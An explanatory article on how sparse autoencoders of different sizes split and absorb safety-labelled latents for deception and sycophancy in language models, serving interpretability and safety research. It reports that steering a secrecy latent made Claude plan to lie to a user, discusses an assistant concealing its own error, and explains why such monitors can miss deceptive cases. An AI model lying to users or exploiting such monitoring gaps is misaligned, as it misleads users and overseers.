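# Feature splitting and absorption: how sparse autoencoders of different sizes divide deception, sycophancy and other safety concepts

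## What a sparse autoencoder dictionary is and what its labels mean

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few parts from a very large set, called the SAE's dictionary. Each part is a latent, and the number of latents is the dictionary's size, or width. Researchers read the texts on which a latent is active and give it a short label. Most labels name ordinary things, such as a bridge or a programming error. Some name safety concerns, such as deception, power-seeking and sycophantic praise, and latents with these labels are called safety-labelled latents.

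Feature splitting and feature absorption make it harder to tell from a safety-labelled latent what a model is doing, such as whether it is deceiving someone when its deception latent is active. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary often has several narrow latents where a smaller one had a single broad latent. In feature absorption, a broad latent remains but can fail to activate on cases its label seems to cover. Both effects depend on how researchers build and train an SAE.

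### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. Interpreting this vector one number, or neuron, at a time mostly fails because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

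The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five artificial concepts into two dimensions and then recover them. When the concepts were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was rare, the network stored extra ones in overlapping directions.

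*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives an example small enough to check by hand. Three directions of length one, each representing a concept, lie in a plane 120 degrees apart, so the inner product of any two is −1/2. If only the first concept is present, with value 1, reading the vector along the three directions gives 1, −1/2 and −1/2. Replacing the negative readings with zero recovers the right answer. If the first two concepts are both present with value 1, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so both values come out at half their size. If all three are equally present, the vectors cancel and the readings are all zero, as if no concept were present. Packing more concepts than dimensions in this way works as long as few concepts are present at once.

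In toy networks the experimenter knows the concepts in advance, but for a real language model superposition is a hypothesis about what the network contains. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models really consist of feature directions or the directions are a convenient description after the fact.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE tries to undo the packing. Let x be the activation vector for one token. The encoder computes a strength for each latent i:

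fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so the latent is off unless x points far enough along the vector eᵢ. The decoder then rebuilds x from the latents that are on:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here c is a constant offset and dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction. Training adjusts eᵢ, bᵢ, dᵢ and c to minimise the average, over a great many tokens, of the loss:

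‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used this form of the loss for Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows in proportion to how strongly each latent is on, so training favors reconstructing x with little total activity. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match. The number λ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty relative to the reconstruction error.

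The loss measures only reconstruction error and latent activity, not meaning or how the model later uses the activation. If two arrangements of latents reconstruct equally well, the one with less activity has the lower loss, even when it divides a concept awkwardly, and this is how absorption begins. In the equations, eᵢ and bᵢ determine when a latent fires, while dᵢ determines what it contributes to the reconstruction. A label normally describes only when the latent fires.

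The penalty also weakens latents that should be active. Later designs control sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest encoder outputs for each token, so developers choose the number of active latents directly. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent and sets any value below it to zero.

### What the trainer chooses and what the data determine

Before training, researchers choose the dictionary size, the strength of the sparsity penalty (λ), the layer to read, the text to run through the model, and the random seed for the starting weights. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, all with λ set to 5. They read the middle layer because they expected to find abstract concepts there. Their text resembled the model's pretraining data and included no conversations in the chat format that Claude's users see.

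Given those choices, the data determine the directions and the conditions under which each latent fires. Templeton and colleagues studied chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that a dictionary is more likely than not to have a latent for a concept once the concept's frequency reaches slightly less than one divided by the number of live latents. Live latents are those that ever fire in a large sample. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60 percent of them. A missing latent for a rare form of deceit may be due to the dictionary size the trainer picked, so it is poor evidence that the model lacks the concept.

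According to the studies that Shi and colleagues review, too few active latents per token produce latents that mix correlated concepts, and too many produce degenerate mixtures. The random seed can also affect which latents reappear in a second training run.

### How a latent gets its label

To label a latent, researchers run a large amount of text through the model and the SAE, collect the passages on which the latent fires most strongly, and ask a person or a language model what those passages have in common. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the top 20 passages. They also had another Claude model rate, from 0 to 3, how well each label fits the text on which its latent fires, using about a thousand firings for each of four showcased latents.

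All of this starts from cases where the latent is on. It measures precision, the share of a latent's firings on which the concept is really present. It has little bearing on recall, the share of true cases on which the latent fires. (Bricken and colleagues call the two specificity and sensitivity.)

Suppose a collection of 10,000 passages contains 200 in which somebody lies. A latent fires on 50 passages, and 48 of those involve a lie.

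| | Latent fires | Latent silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody lies | 48 | 152 | 200 |
| Nobody lies | 2 | 9,798 | 9,800 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Precision is 48/50, or 96 percent, and recall is 48/200, or 24 percent. The 20 strongest firings could easily all be lies, which would make "lying" a natural label. The person who writes the label never sees the 152 missed lies. When this latent fires, the chance of a lie rises from 2 percent to 96 percent. When it doesn't fire, the chance falls only from 2 percent to about 1.5 percent, which provides almost no reassurance.

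Real latents show the same gap. Bricken and colleagues studied one that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens, but 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent fired and 98 percent of those on which it fired strongly. But in a random sample, the latent did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic latent fired in exactly those places.

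Abstract concepts are harder to check because nobody has a complete list of true cases. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they had no rigorous, scalable measure of recall. In July 2024, a follow-up on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its work, tried to measure recall for three of the latents they had showcased. The team had Claude rate snippets of text for relevance to each label and found that the latents did not fire at all on most of the highest-rated snippets. The "brain sciences" latent did not fire anywhere in a passage about the regrowth of nerve fibres, which Claude had rated 10 for relevance. Other latents fired on some of the missed text, including one that tends to fire near the word "brain". The team advised caution in describing a latent as if it fully represented a concept.

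Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, ran a gentler test at larger scale. They gave a language model 15 passages on which a latent fires, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those made the latent fire. The test doesn't use labels, so a latent can't fail just because its label is too broad. In a dictionary of a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, 1,347 of the latents they tested had labels that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated check. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges who did not know where the passages came from rated 79 percent of the new passages on which the latent did not fire as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 percent of genuine examples.

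Most latents did well on this test, with averages of 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in dictionaries of a million. The decline with size is probably more informative than the averages, which overstate how well the dictionaries perform. Tian and colleagues left out rare latents and those that need a long context, which removed 79 percent of the latents at the largest size. The new passages also resemble text already known to activate the latent. A label such as "brain sciences" covers far more than such text, which would explain why the Anthropic team so often found no activation.

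Another reason a convincing label is weak evidence is that people can often find a pattern in the sentences that score highest along a direction, even if the direction is random. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) in which people looked for such patterns in BERT, an older language model. They found patterns for 80 percent of the model's own coordinates and 82 percent of randomly drawn directions, compared with 14 percent of random sets of sentences.

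### Parents, children and three tests of a latent

Many concepts are special cases of broader ones. For example, algebra is a kind of mathematics, and a white lie is a kind of lie. The broader concept is the parent and the special case is the child, so the parent is present whenever the child is. A dictionary can have latents for both, but the parent's latent may then fail to activate when the child's does.

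Researchers can check a latent against a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest statements, to detect a concept in the activations. They name the concept before training a probe, whereas they label an SAE's latents after training. The labelled examples also include cases that a latent misses, so researchers can use them to measure its recall. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but not that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues point out that probes can read many properties of the input even from networks with random, untrained weights.

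Ablation and steering test for use. Both replace the activation vector with

x′ = x + (v − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

and let the model carry on from there. With v = 0 the latent's contribution disappears, which is ablation. With v at some chosen value, often several times the highest that the latent ever reaches by itself, the operation is steering. When Bricken and colleagues ablated the Arabic latent, their model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. When Templeton and colleagues steered a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

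Steering usually activates a latent in contexts where it would have been off, and at strengths that never occur naturally. It therefore shows what a direction can do to the output, which may differ from what it does in ordinary use. Ablation stays closer to ordinary use, but a weak effect is ambiguous because other latents may carry the same concept. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a concept on six levels, from its statistical presence in the activations up to an account that predicts behaviour it was not fitted to. A probe supports claims at the lowest two levels and an intervention supports claims at the fifth, but a label alone comes with neither test.

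### What the label "deception" can suggest

Someone who sees an active latent labelled "deception" might conclude that the text concerns lying, that the model is able to lie, or that the model is lying at that moment. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic drew this distinction when they published their safety-labelled latents, and they warned against inferring much from the mere existence of such latents. A model trained on many stories of betrayal ought to have some way of representing betrayal.

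The three conclusions need different evidence. The strongest activations can support the first because they are samples of text, often film dialogue or forum posts in which other people do the deceiving. Steering provides evidence about the second. When the researchers artificially increased the activation of a latent for secrecy, Claude planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user, so it was capable of that behaviour. The third requires cases in which the model itself asserts something that it represents as false, and evidence that the latent fires in those cases but not in comparable honest ones. Precision on stories about liars does not show this. Templeton and colleagues make a similar point about a latent for dangerous AI, which might fire because the model has malicious goals or because the model is explaining that its makers trained it to be harmless.

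Even the first and most modest conclusion depends on which dictionary the investigator used. A larger dictionary for the same model may replace the single latent for deception with several narrower ones that have other labels. If the latents change with the size of the dictionary, what can anyone learn about the model from the label on one of them?

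## Feature splitting, and how deception and sycophancy are divided in Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues introduced the term "feature splitting" in 2023, after training dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on the same layer of a very small language model. Their clearest example was base64, which encodes computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The smallest dictionary had one latent for base64, which seemed to fire on every token in base64 text. The middle dictionary had three, and the largest had many more.

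The researchers first studied one of the three latents in the middle dictionary alone and found that it missed some base64 strings for no obvious reason. The other two explained the gaps. One of the three fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third fires on base64 strings that encode readable text. The researchers worked this out from its strong response to the token ICAgICAg, which decodes to six spaces. Together the three cover about the same tokens as the single latent in the smallest dictionary. The larger dictionary revealed that the model distinguishes encoded text from other encoded data, which nobody had set out to test.

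The narrower latents also differ in their effects on the model's predictions. In the smallest dictionary, a latent for "the" in mathematical writing raises the probability of general mathematical words such as "denominator" and "theorem". In the largest of the three, a latent for "the" in machine-learning text raises the probability of "dataset" and "classifier", and one for "the" in abstract algebra does the same for "quotient" and "subgroup". An even larger dictionary had more than a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts.

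Bricken and colleagues found that latents can both split and merge from one dictionary size to the next, so these families do not form a neat tree. A narrow latent in a large dictionary may correspond to more than one latent in a smaller one, or to none.

Templeton and colleagues saw the same thing in Claude 3 Sonnet, a far larger model. Their dictionary of about 1 million latents had one latent for San Francisco. The dictionary of 4 million had two in its place, and the dictionary of 34 million had eleven. The new latents had decoder directions close to the original's and covered more specific subjects. One word can activate several related latents. The five latents in the largest dictionary that were most active on "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" were for the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular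 bridges, and famous landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

### Why splitting lowers the loss

A small calculation shows why a larger dictionary tends to divide a concept. Suppose a model's activation vector for any passage about lying is the sum of two perpendicular parts. One has length 4 and is the same for every kind of lie. The other has length 3 and depends on the kind of lie, such as a fraud or a white lie. The whole vector then has length 5. The table compares three sets of latents, using the SAE's loss with λ = 1 and ignoring the slight weakening of active latents that the penalty causes.

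| Latents in the dictionary | Squared error | Total activity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for lying in general | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| One for lying in general, plus one for each kind of lie | 0 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7 |
| One for each kind of lie, none for lying in general | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Of the three arrangements, the one with no latent for lying has the lowest loss for any λ below 9. Each of its latents adds the shared part and the specific part in one step, which takes less activity than adding them separately. If the specific parts are also at right angles to one another, the decoder directions of any two narrow latents have a cosine similarity of 16/25, or 0.64. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) This fits the finding that split latents lie close together.

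The saving applies only to passages about that kind of lie, so its effect on the average loss depends on how common those passages are. A small dictionary has too few latents for every variety of every concept. So as the dictionary grows, common varieties are the most likely to get their own latents.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of latents that an SAE would find if its dictionary had no size limit, with similar latents packed in tight clusters. A small dictionary would then summarize that set coarsely and a large one would show more detail, so choosing exactly the right size would matter little. They also acknowledged that a model might represent some concepts as a continuous range of values, like positions on a curve. In that case, no finite list of directions would be uniquely correct, and splitting could continue for as long as the dictionary grew.

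Splitting can also happen when the data has no finer structure. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues (2025), who generated artificial data as two clouds of random points in 100 dimensions. A correct dictionary needed only two latents, but a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two for every penalty weight up to about 7. More data would not have changed the result, because the construction did not depend on the sample.

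Makelov and colleagues also found a less tidy split in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, where a two-way distinction about position in a sentence-completion task was spread over at least ten latents. Each latent fired on a small group of prompts with no recognisable theme, and the groups hardly overlapped. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that these latents play different roles in the model.

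The base64 and "the" latents have better support because they differ in what they make the model predict. Deception latents would need the same kind of evidence. If a large dictionary has separate latents for fraud and for white lies, that alone is a poor reason to think the model treats the two differently.

### How to detect a split

Researchers can detect splitting by using labelled examples to train a series of sparse probes, each limited to k latents. The first probe uses the single latent that best identifies the concept, the second uses two latents, and the third uses three. If a probe with k + 1 latents does clearly better than one with k, the added latent captures part of the concept that the others missed.

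Suppose 100 passages in a test set involve a lie. One latent fires on 50 of them, a second on 30 others and a third on another 15, and none of the three latents fires on an honest passage. The table gives each probe's recall and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

| Latents the probe may read | Lies found | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50% | 0.67 |
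| 2 | 80 | 80% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 95 | 95% | 0.97 |

The gains of 0.22 and 0.08 suggest that the dictionary divides lying among at least three latents. A fourth latent that fires only on lies the others already fire on would not improve the score. A low cut-off for what counts as a clear gain will pick up chance improvements, while a high one will miss latents that each cover a few cases. The added latent may also improve the score for a reason unrelated to lying. For example, if most of the lies in the test set come from film scripts, a latent for film dialogue will help the probe.

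Researchers can find related latents without labelled examples by comparing when the latents fire. Bricken and colleagues compared latents from dictionaries of different sizes by calculating the cosine similarity of their activations across many tokens. They calculated it twice for each pair, once on the tokens where the first latent fired and once on the tokens where the second fired, and kept the higher figure. They treated latents as related if this figure was above about 0.4.

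The restriction matters when one latent is much narrower than the other. Suppose a broad latent fires on 1,000 tokens, a narrow one fires on 100 of those, and both always fire at the same strength. Their similarity is 0.32 over all 1,000 tokens, which is below the cut-off, but 1 over the 100 tokens where the narrow latent fires.

### How splitting weakens each latent's measured role

A latent that shares a concept with other latents will look less important than one that represents the concept alone. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) works this out for attention, the part of a language model that moves information between tokens. An attention layer scores each pair of tokens and moves more information between pairs with higher scores. Liu and Deng use the model's weights to calculate how strongly each latent's decoder direction would affect those scores.

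Suppose a small dictionary has one latent with decoder direction d and a score of s. A larger dictionary might rebuild the same vector with two latents that fire together, with directions αd and (1 − α)d, where α is between 0 and 1. Their scores are then αs and (1 − α)s. If s is 10, α is 0.6 and the researcher ignores scores below 8, the original latent passes but its two replacements, which score 6 and 4, do not, even though their combined effect on the model is the same.

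Liu and Deng suggest that this might partly explain a large difference between two open models. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents for Google's Gemma-2-9B, 54 percent passed their test for one specialised role in attention, compared with about 10 percent in a dictionary of 32,768 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. But Liu and Deng did not measure splitting, and the gap could have other causes. The models differ in design, and the test is harder to pass in a larger dictionary because every latent competes with all the others.

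The same arithmetic applies to ablation. If a latent supplies 60 percent of a vector, ablating it leaves the other 40 percent in place. In many splits, including the base64 one, the narrow latents fire largely on different tokens, so ablating one has its full effect on its own cases and almost none on the rest. If a latent covers 30 percent of lies, ablating it leaves the other 70 percent nearly unchanged. A researcher who averaged over all lies could wrongly conclude that the model makes little use of any representation of lying. Ablating all the latents in the split together avoids this mistake, but only if the researcher knows which ones they are.

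Splitting may also explain why Templeton and colleagues usually had to steer a latent beyond its natural range to get interesting results. They suspected this was because they changed one latent at a time, while several latents with related meanings would normally be active together.

### Which concepts get a latent of their own

Both splitting and whether a concept has a latent at all depend on how often the concept occurs. To test whether a concept had a latent, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude short prompts that named it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude described what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any description matched the concept specifically. They did this for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories and compared the results with how often each name appeared in text similar to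 the SAE's training data.

The frequency rule held in all three dictionaries, with a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The larger two dictionaries have far fewer live latents than their size suggests, because many of their latents are dead, meaning that they did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Dictionary | Dead latents | Live latents | One over the number of live latents |
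|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | about 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | about 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | about 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

The largest dictionary therefore has 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live ones. The number of San Francisco latents grew at almost the same rate, from one to two to eleven, though that may be a coincidence. In the small model, the number of base64 latents grew from one to three while the dictionary grew eightfold.

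Templeton and colleagues speculated that the rule reflects Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item in a collection is about 1/n as frequent as the most common one. The millionth most common concept would then be about a tenth as frequent as the hundred-thousandth. If SAEs learn concepts roughly in order of frequency, larger SAEs would add rarer concepts.

The rule implies that SAEs may need to be much larger to capture some of the behaviour that safety researchers most want to detect. One example is an AI assistant concealing its own error from a user. Nobody has measured how often text describes this, but if it comes up once in 100 million tokens, a dictionary would need roughly 100 million live latents to include it, more than eight times as many as the largest one had. If 65 percent of latents were again dead, the full dictionary would need nearly 300 million. The SAE would also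 need far more training data, 100 billion tokens if learning a concept took 1,000 examples.

Even if a latent for this concept existed, researchers might not notice it. A concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens has about a 90 percent chance of never appearing in a sample of 10 million, so they would probably count its latent as dead.

The dictionaries are more likely to have latents for more familiar kinds of concealment. If stories about people hiding their mistakes come up once in a million tokens, the 4-million and 34-million dictionaries would probably have a latent for them, and the smallest might. These estimates extend the rule beyond what Templeton and colleagues tested, because they chose concepts that a single word can name, and searching for a word would not find every case of concealment.

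A model can have information about something that has no dedicated latent. The largest dictionary had no latent for about 40 percent of London boroughs, but Claude could list every borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. Templeton and colleagues point out that several broader latents can identify something together. For example, a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would be enough to pick out New York City.

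An assistant hiding its own error might similarly activate latents for AI systems, mistakes and secrecy. But an honest assistant could activate the same three while explaining how a software company covered up a fault, so the combination identifies the topics but may not identify who is hiding what.

One remedy, proposed by a LessWrong commenter who had helped train SAEs, is to add many examples of the concepts of interest to the training text. An SAE that the commenter's group trained only on chess data learned only latents about chess. Adding conversations in which assistants conceal errors would make that concept more frequent, so by the frequency rule a smaller dictionary would be enough.

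### The latents for deception and sycophancy

Templeton and colleagues listed 90 latents that might matter for safety, grouped under eleven headings. Of these, 68 come from the largest dictionary, 22 from the smallest and none from the middle one. Claude wrote most of the labels. The heading "Deception and social manipulation" has ten entries.

| What the latent responds to, according to its label | Dictionary |
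|---|---|
| People or things that someone has deceived | 34 million |
| People fooling or tricking others | 34 million |
| People misleading others, or institutions misleading the public | 34 million |
| Getting close to someone for a hidden reason | 34 million |
| Seeming harmless while being dangerous | 1 million |
| Stating an opinion or argument | 34 million |
| Expressing empathy or relating to another person's experience | 34 million |
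| Pretending to do something, or lying about what one has done | 34 million |
| Revealing one's true goals after some event | 34 million |
| Biding one's time or pretending until the right moment | 34 million |

Some of these latents concern the victim, others concern the deceiver, and two concern plans that unfold over time. The latent for lying about one's actions is the closest match for an assistant concealing an error, but its label is about people. The latents for opinion and empathy seem out of place, since most people who state an opinion or express sympathy are not deceiving anyone.

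The nine or ten latents in the list could be parts of a general deception latent that has split, but they could just as easily represent different aspects of the same events. When a con artist tricks a victim, the latents for trickery, for the victim and for false friendship might all fire on the same passage. In a split like the base64 one, each latent instead fires on some of the tokens that a broader latent used to cover. Telling these cases apart requires data on when the latents fire together, which the labels don't include.

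Sycophancy is even more scattered. In AI safety, sycophancy usually means telling users what they want to hear, even when it is false. None of the eleven headings is about sycophancy, but the report's main text presents three latents under that name.

The first, from the largest dictionary, is an empathy or "yeah, me too" latent. Its top examples include film characters who reply that they are orphans too, or that they also wear braces. The same latent appears in the deception list as empathy. The second, from the smallest dictionary, is a latent for effusive praise, with examples such as flattery of the emperor Nero. The third, from the largest dictionary, is a latent for sarcastic praise, which responds to forum posts that mock someone's supposed genius. The published lists put this third latent under "Bias and misinformation".

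All three latents are plausibly related to sycophancy, but someone who monitored only one would get a very different impression of Claude depending on which they chose. Sarcastic praise is close to the opposite of flattery. A model that gently agrees with a user's mistaken belief about medicine might activate none of the three. In an appendix on steering, the report briefly mentions a latent for agreement, which sounds closer to the usual meaning of sycophancy but isn't in the safety lists.

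The smallest dictionary has a latent for effusive praise, while the largest has one for sarcastic praise and another for exaggerated descriptions of products in advertisements. These could be two of the latents that the broader one split into, or they could be unrelated latents that happen to involve compliments. Comparing their decoder directions and firing patterns would help to determine which, but the published lists give only labels and example texts.

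Templeton and colleagues examined the neighbours of an abstract latent that responds to inner conflict and dilemmas, which has some bearing on honesty. Its neighbourhood had regions for balancing trade-offs, for opposing principles and legal conflict, and for guilt and emotional struggle. These regions did not separate cleanly, unlike the latents around immunology, which formed distinct clusters. Abstract concepts such as deception may also divide without clear boundaries.

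### How many safety latents reappear in the larger dictionary

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 LessWrong post, tried to test whether SAEs of different sizes find the same safety concepts. Its author took the 22 safety-labelled latents from the smallest SAE and searched the published lists for related latents from the largest. Seven had a match. For example, the smaller SAE's latent for villainous plots to take over the world matched one for the desire to seize power. The other 15, including latents for betrayal, phishing and spying, had no match. The author concluded that SAEs do not find a consistent set of latents, and worried that the random seed might determine whether a latent very important for safety appears.

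A commenter replied that the published lists were never exhaustive. The commenter was 80 percent confident that a search of the full dictionary would find counterparts for at least some of the 15, but noted that nobody outside Anthropic could run that search. The author accepted that the lists might be incomplete, but thought some pairs matched too neatly for the researchers to have checked latents at random.

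Templeton and colleagues mostly searched for latents by writing prompts about a concept and seeing which latents activated. They sometimes had Claude generate the prompts, for example about AIs that pretend to be good. Similar prompts would tend to find similar latents in both dictionaries, which could explain the neat pairs. The method could also leave large gaps where the researchers searched only one dictionary for a topic.

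The lists have gaps of this kind. All five entries under "Situational awareness" come from the smallest dictionary, so none had a candidate under the same heading, and they make up a third of the 15 failures. All eleven entries under "Dangers of artificial intelligence" come from the largest dictionary, but the main text of the report describes a latent in the smallest one for an AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. The published lists omit that latent, along with the latents for secrecy and effusive praise that Templeton and colleagues used in steering.

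The matching also depends on wording. The author counted betrayal as having no counterpart, but the main text uses the name "treacherous turns" for a latent that the lists describe as people revealing their true goals. Under that name, it might have counted as a match. A stricter reader, however, might reject the author's match between "seeming benign but being dangerous underneath" and a latent for fooling and tricking people. The figure of 7 out of 22 therefore measures how much two incomplete lists overlap, and is weak evidence about the dictionaries.

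Counting at most one match for each latent also hides possible splits. The smallest dictionary has one listed latent for biological weapons, and the author paired it with one from the largest. But the same heading includes five latents from the largest dictionary whose labels mention biological weapons, and two more for engineering viruses to be more dangerous. This looks more like the San Francisco example than anything in the deception list. Several of the labels are too similar to show how the latents differ.

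### The missing test for deception

The published lists include many narrow latents related to deception, but they do not show how a single "lying" latent splits. Tracing this would require starting with such a latent in the smallest dictionary and finding the latents that cover its cases in the 4-million and 34-million dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues did this for San Francisco but published nothing comparable for lying.

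"Scaling Monosemanticity" warns that feature splitting could distort conclusions about safety. It gives the example of "messy feature splitting", in which an SAE might group fine-grained concepts about AIs or dishonesty in different ways, which might change some of the paper's results. The paper says it found no evidence of this, but it reports no test that compared dishonesty latents across the three dictionaries, so the lack of evidence is not very reassuring.

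Outside researchers can't run the test on Claude 3 Sonnet because Anthropic has not released the model. They could run it on an open model, but as of late 2026 no published study seems to have done so. The closest recent work, *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), compares how well probes detect several kinds of lie from the ordinary activations of Gemma-2-27B, another of Google's open models, and from SAE latents at a single layer. Using the latents did not clearly improve detection overall, although it helped some probes in one setting where deception overlapped with other safety-related signals. The comparison shows how much information about lying the latents preserve together, but not how a dictionary divides lying among them.

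A direct test could use Google's Gemma Scope collection, which includes SAEs of different sizes for the same layer of the same model. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and found that some latents in the larger one have no close match in the smaller. A study of lying could apply the same pair to honest and deceptive statements made by the model itself. Sparse probes would show how many latents from each dictionary it takes to identify the deceptive statements. Ablating those latents separately and then together would show whether the latents have different effects. Counting the lies that activate none of them would also be important, because a larger dictionary can lose cases that a broad latent used to cover.

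## Feature absorption: why a general latent fails to fire where it should

A dictionary for an early layer of Gemma 2 2B has a latent that seems to detect words beginning with S. In one sample prompt, it fires on every such word except "short". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) traced the gap to another latent, which fires on "short" and variants such as "SHORT" and also represents the fact that the word begins with S. They called this feature absorption. A general parent latent does not fire on some of its cases because a more specific child latent carries the parent's direction in those cases.

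Ordinary splitting is easier to notice than absorption. Another Gemma dictionary has two latents for the letter L, one for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and one for those that begin with a capital. Anyone looking for L latents would recognise both. Adding the second latent to a sparse probe raised its F1 score by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. But someone looking for S latents has no reason to examine one whose top examples all contain the word "short". A single word also makes up so few of the S cases that adding its latent to a probe would hardly change the score.

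### Why absorption lowers the loss

Suppose a parent concept is present on 25 percent of inputs and a child concept on 5 percent, always together with the parent. The parent adds a unit vector p to the activation, and the child adds a unit vector c at right angles to p. The activation is then p on 20 percent of inputs and p + c on 5 percent.

The obvious dictionary has one latent with decoder direction p and another with decoder direction c. Total activity is 1 when the parent is alone and 2 when both are present, so the average sparsity penalty (before multiplying by λ) is

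0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30

Now give the child latent the decoder direction (p + c)/√2, which also has length one. When both concepts are present, this latent can rebuild p + c by itself at strength √2, and the parent latent can stay off. The average penalty becomes

0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × √2 ≈ 0.271

The parent latent now fires on only 20 of every 25 inputs that contain the parent feature, and the reconstruction is the same, so the loss is lower. The latent's recall is 80 percent, but its precision is still perfect, so a label written from its firings would look correct.

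The encoder can prevent the parent latent from firing when the child feature is present. If the parent latent's encoder vector is p − c, the activation p gives 1, while p + c gives 1 − 1 = 0. The decoder direction is still exactly p, so a researcher who inspected only the decoder would see a perfect representation of the parent.

Chanin and colleagues prove that the penalty keeps falling along one path from separate latents to full absorption. Along this path, δ rises from 0 to 1, the parent's encoder vector is p − δc, and the child's decoder direction is c + δp. When both concepts are present, the parent latent fires at 1 − δ and the child latent supplies the missing δ. With the frequencies above, the penalty is 0.20 + 0.05(2 − δ), which falls from 0.30 to 0.25. It ends below 0.271 because their proof doesn't penalize the child's decoder direction for growing longer. If the penalty also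 counts that length, as in the loss that Templeton and colleagues used, it becomes 0.20 + 0.05(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)). This also falls continuously, ending at 0.271, so training could move gradually into absorption without the loss ever rising.

Absorption reduces the sparsity penalty more when the child has more content of its own. If c has length s instead of 1, the penalty for an input with both concepts is 1 + s with separate latents and √(1 + s²) with a combined one. The difference is 0.59 when s is 1 and 0.90 when s is 5, and as s grows it approaches 1, the whole penalty for firing the parent latent. The cosine similarity between the combined direction and the parent's also falls, from 0.71 when s is 1 to 0.20 when s is 5. Comparing decoder directions is therefore least likely to reveal absorption where it reduces the penalty most.

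A parent usually has more than one child. The next table covers the case where the children never occur together, each is present on 5 percent of inputs, and the parent is still present on 25 percent.

| Children with their own latents | Penalty with separate latents | Penalty with absorption | Recall of the parent latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.271 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.312 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.354 | 0% |

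In the last row, the children cover every case, so the parent latent never fires and the dictionary has only the five narrow latents, which is feature splitting. Absorption is the intermediate state, in which the parent latent fires only on the cases its children don't cover. Because common varieties of a concept tend to get their own latents first, a general latent could fire mainly on the unusual ones.

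This calculation applies even when a model stores no more concepts than it has dimensions. Shi and colleagues point out that two perpendicular directions are enough to produce absorption, so it can occur even if the model represents parent and child separately and without interference.

### Full and partial absorption in artificial data

Chanin and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with the same frequencies. They used four concepts with mutually perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space and trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million samples. One concept was present in 25 percent of samples and the other three in 5 percent each. When the four concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly.

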